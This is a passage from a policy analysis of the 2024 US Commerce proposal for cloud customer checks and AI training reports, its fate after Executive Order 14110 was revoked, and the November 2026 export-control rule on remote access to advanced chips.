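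The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to keep the reporting duty but be allowed to rely on a customer's certification of whether its model met the definition. This would cost little and protect honest providers from penalties. But the Coalition argued in the same comment that determined attackers would open accounts with stolen identities, and people who do that would presumably lie about their models too. Billing records could expose some of the lies. A customer who certifies that it is not training a large model, and then uses 69 million chip-hours, should at least have to explain what it is doing. The Coalition did not propose such a check for AI, although it accepted that providers verifying identity should not rely on a statement they have specific reasons to think is false.

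CSET analysts Feldgoise and Dohmen agreed with the associations that the AI reports should wait. They advised BIS to proceed for now with customer identification alone, and to add AI reports only after persuading allies to adopt matching rules. Otherwise, they warned, allies might resent their developers' information going to the US government, and developers might move to non-American providers. They considered a compute threshold imperfect but probably the best option. A threshold set too low would give BIS more reports than it could review, while one set too high might miss smaller models with worrying abilities.

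They also raised an objection that the associations had not, which was that BIS had not explained why it wanted to monitor the training of models more than their use. Much of the harm depends on what people do with a model, and an attacker can skip training by using a model that someone else has released, as criminals had already done with Meta's Llama 2. This objection would apply even if the reports were legal and easy to write.

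CSET's analysts disagreed with ITI about identity checks, however. They called customer identification "an important and appropriate first step" and thought it could help deter attackers, while the associations thought it would not. But the analysts wanted BIS to work closely with providers to make the checks effective and not too costly.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, wanted a stronger rule. In its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024), it argued that BIS would mostly review providers' written procedures and do little to check whether providers followed them. It recommended that each provider submit a small random sample of case studies every year, showing how it applied its CIP or abuse deterrence program to real customers. That seems an easy way to find out whether the procedures work, though providers would probably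 have to remove customers' identifying details to avoid another conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

The Center for AI Policy also wanted reports on foreign purchases of cloud resources that were likely to make it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argued that an earlier national emergency over such weapons gave Commerce the authority to require these reports. They would address a more serious danger than many cyberattacks, but would worsen the visibility problem, because a provider that can't tell whether a model writes malicious code is unlikely to know whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

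### Would a country limit work?

The associations suggested limiting the reports to countries of concern to avoid damaging relations with allies who rely on American cloud services. They did not name the countries or say whether the limit should depend on the customer's location, its place of registration or the nationality of its owners.

Under any of these tests, Vestmar and most companies in Europe and Japan would not have to report. BIS would receive fewer reports and could examine each more closely. A limit would also address part of CSET's concern about allies. But Commerce would lose information about how companies in allied countries protect their models from theft, and a hostile government could gain as much from stealing a Norwegian model as from training its own.

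A reporting duty limited to countries of concern is also easier to evade than one covering all foreigners. A company in a country of concern could rent through a subsidiary in Singapore or a reseller in Frankfurt. An ownership test would catch a subsidiary that names its parent, but not one that hides behind a front man. SIIA warned that attackers could use third parties to mask the real owners of an account, and the US-China Business Council wrote that attackers could supply valid company details. Both groups were arguing against identity checks, but their points apply equally to a country limit, which works only if the provider knows who its customer is. The associations were asking for less emphasis on identity checks while also asking for a reporting duty that would depend on them more.

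Evasion is somewhat harder for training jobs because they are so large. An unknown company with no products would attract attention if it ordered 100,000 chips, whereas an attacker can rent a single server almost unnoticed. But an established reseller might place large orders routinely. If BIS had wanted a country limit, it would have done better to base it on the customer's ultimate ownership rather than its address, and to make resellers apply the same test.

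## What became of the rule?

Commerce appears never to have finished the rule, and no final version had been found by early December 2026. By the time comments closed on 29 April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 522 submissions, compared with 21 in 2021, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The law firm expected a final rule with new duties for cloud providers and their foreign resellers, and was unsure only whether Commerce would narrow them.

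It is harder to tell whether the proposal is still officially pending. A proposed rule doesn't expire, so it can remain unfinished for years. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* gave its status as "processing consultation", unchanged since the day comments closed. But these entries may have stayed the same only because there was nothing new to record.

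The Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of planned rules, doesn't settle the proposal's status either. The proposal is not among the planned, completed or withdrawn rules in the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the trade-related part of Commerce's 2025 agenda. (One item concerns cloud computing, but it covers products from companies controlled by foreign adversaries.) The full agenda may still have included the proposal. The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) states that agencies list rules separately if they expect no action within twelve months, and that they need not list rules on military or foreign affairs at all. No notice of withdrawal has turned up. The proposal is probably dormant, though its formal status is unconfirmed.

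### The loss of Biden's AI order

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. *Taking Stock* (2025), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, concluded that the cloud proposal no longer appeared to have authorization to proceed. That conclusion is reasonable for the AI training reports but probably too broad for the identity checks.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives powers to the president, who normally passes them to a department through an executive order. Biden's order did this for the AI reports. When Trump revoked the order, Commerce lost its presidential instruction to require the reports, along with the section that extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. The statute did not change, so Trump could restore either part with a new order.

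The proposed identity checks on a provider's own foreign customers rest on Trump's 2021 Executive Order 13984. No revocation of that order has turned up, but neither has official confirmation that it is still in force. The order also depends on the national emergency over cyberattacks, which lapses unless the president renews it each year. If both are still in place, Commerce could finalize the identity checks without the AI reporting requirement.

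ArentFox Schiff thought the revocation also left BIS without authority for its separate September 2024 proposal to require reports from American AI developers themselves. No final version of that rule has been found either.

### From cloud rules to export controls

Meanwhile, policy on foreign use of American computing moved to export controls, the rules on selling sensitive goods and technology abroad. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations. This left a large gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip without a US license could rent the same chip in another country.

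In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the chips worldwide with what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. ITI opposed the rule before it came out, this time in its own letter. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Jason Oxman, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that rushing such a complex rule could have "significant adverse consequences". ITI wanted Commerce to issue a proposal instead, so that companies could comment before anything became binding. Freifeld (2025), in *Tech group urges US to halt rule*, also reported ITI's argument that the restrictions would cede the global market to competitors. She named Amazon and Microsoft, both large cloud providers, among ITI's members.

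BIS went ahead with the rule anyway, and it took effect on 13 January, six days after the letter, although companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for a group of 18 countries that included the United States. Most other countries received a fixed allocation of computing power. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

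In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove it until November 2026. The announcement made it unclear whether Chinese companies' operations outside China still needed licenses for advanced chips. About a year later, Commerce said in guidance that they did, as reported in NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

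Customer checks also reappeared in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, which set conditions for exporting certain chips to China. One condition was that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have required checks by every American cloud provider that lacked an exemption.

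### The remote access rule

BIS closed much of the gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It is an "interim final rule", which binds companies while the agency is still taking comments. ITI had objected to the same procedure in January 2025. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

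The rule requires a license to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the exporter has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. BIS will decide applications case by case.

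The requirement also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data center in Malaysia first serves local banks and later rents a large part of its capacity to a company from Shanghai, the change can require a license even though no chip moves. Data centers that served such companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

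Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" computing power at 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

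989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The same calculation for three generations of Nvidia chips, based on their published speeds, gives:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s would cost about $13 million a year, a large order for most companies but a small one for a leading AI developer. The interim test for the 2024 reports required a far larger cluster of roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the test's 10^26 operations.

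A customer can't avoid the threshold just by dividing its work between sites that operate as one. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A customer might still avoid the threshold by renting 500 H100s from each of several unrelated operators, although training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

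The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS doesn't think these systems pose the same security threat. A data center might find it hard to tell whether a customer uses its chips only for recommendations, since the same chips can train a language model.

Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips there without a license if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Commerce warned that if countries tolerate evasion, it might restrict imports from them or tighten their access to chips.

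BIS created new requirements and also took positions on the legal status of data centers that had already given remote access to companies from China and the other listed countries. Morrison Foerster found some of these positions open to challenge, and operators that had relied on the older advice may dispute them.

### How do the two rules compare?

Both rules deal with foreigners renting computing power, but they regulate different companies. The 2026 rule is tied to the chips, so it also covers a foreign data center operator when no American provider is involved.

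| | 2024 proposal | 2026 remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Exporters of advanced chips and foreign data center operators |
| Customers of concern | All foreign persons | Companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there |
| Location of the machines | Anywhere, if an American provider offers the service | Outside the United States |
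| Customer checks | A written identification program for all foreign customers | Due diligence on customers, including direct or indirect ownership |
| What the seller must know about use | That a deal could result in training a covered AI model | That a data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to covered companies |
| What goes to Commerce | Yearly certifications, and a report on each covered training deal | A license application |
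| Permission needed | No | Yes |

The 2026 rule uses the same export-control definition of "knowledge" as the proposal, but the facts are easier to establish. A data center has to find out where a customer's ultimate parent is based and how many chips the customer can use. It doesn't have to judge whether an unfinished model will be good at cyberattacks, or describe how the customer protects its weights. Ownership can still be hard to trace through several layers of companies, and the recommender exemption again raises the question of what the customer is doing.

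The 2026 rule is stricter where it applies, because the parties must get a license first. It covers both training a model and running an existing one. But Commerce learns less about anyone the rule doesn't cover, because there is no general duty to report foreign training runs.

Suppose a Shanghai company wants to rent 1,000 H100s, which total about 15.8 million TPP. If it rents them from a Malaysian operator that owns its machines, the 2026 rule requires a license. The 2024 proposal would not have applied, because the operator is neither an American provider nor a reseller of one. If the company instead rents chips in Virginia from an American provider, the 2024 proposal would have required an identity check, though probably no AI report under the interim test. The 2026 rule would not require a license, because the data center is not overseas.

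Vestmar, the hypothetical Norwegian company, would have been subject to both halves of the 2024 proposal. It falls outside the new remote access control because its parent is not in a listed country. If an individual Chinese investor bought 30 percent of its shares, that alone would not move its headquarters or give it a Chinese parent, but a data center would have to consider the investment when checking Vestmar's ownership.

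The 2026 rule therefore has the kind of country limit that the joint letter suggested for the AI reports, though this doesn't show that the letter influenced it. American chip controls already focused on China and other listed countries, and BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls". The policies also differ, because the 2026 rule can stop a deal altogether, while the associations were discussing a reporting requirement and wanted fewer reports about customers in allied countries.

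### Congress and ITI

Some members of Congress wanted to cover American data centers as well. On 26 June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect misuse of their services. Gottheimer said that it would give companies "legal clarity" to do so, which suggests that some providers doubt whether they can make such reports now, probably in part because of the Stored Communications Act.

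The bill is much weaker than the 2024 proposal because providers could choose to report nothing. But they would report only customers they already suspected, so they would not have to report ordinary foreign developers. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced since June. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

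Moolenaar also welcomed the remote access rule, calling it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). No response from ITI had turned up by early December 2026, but ITI still had more than a month to file comments.
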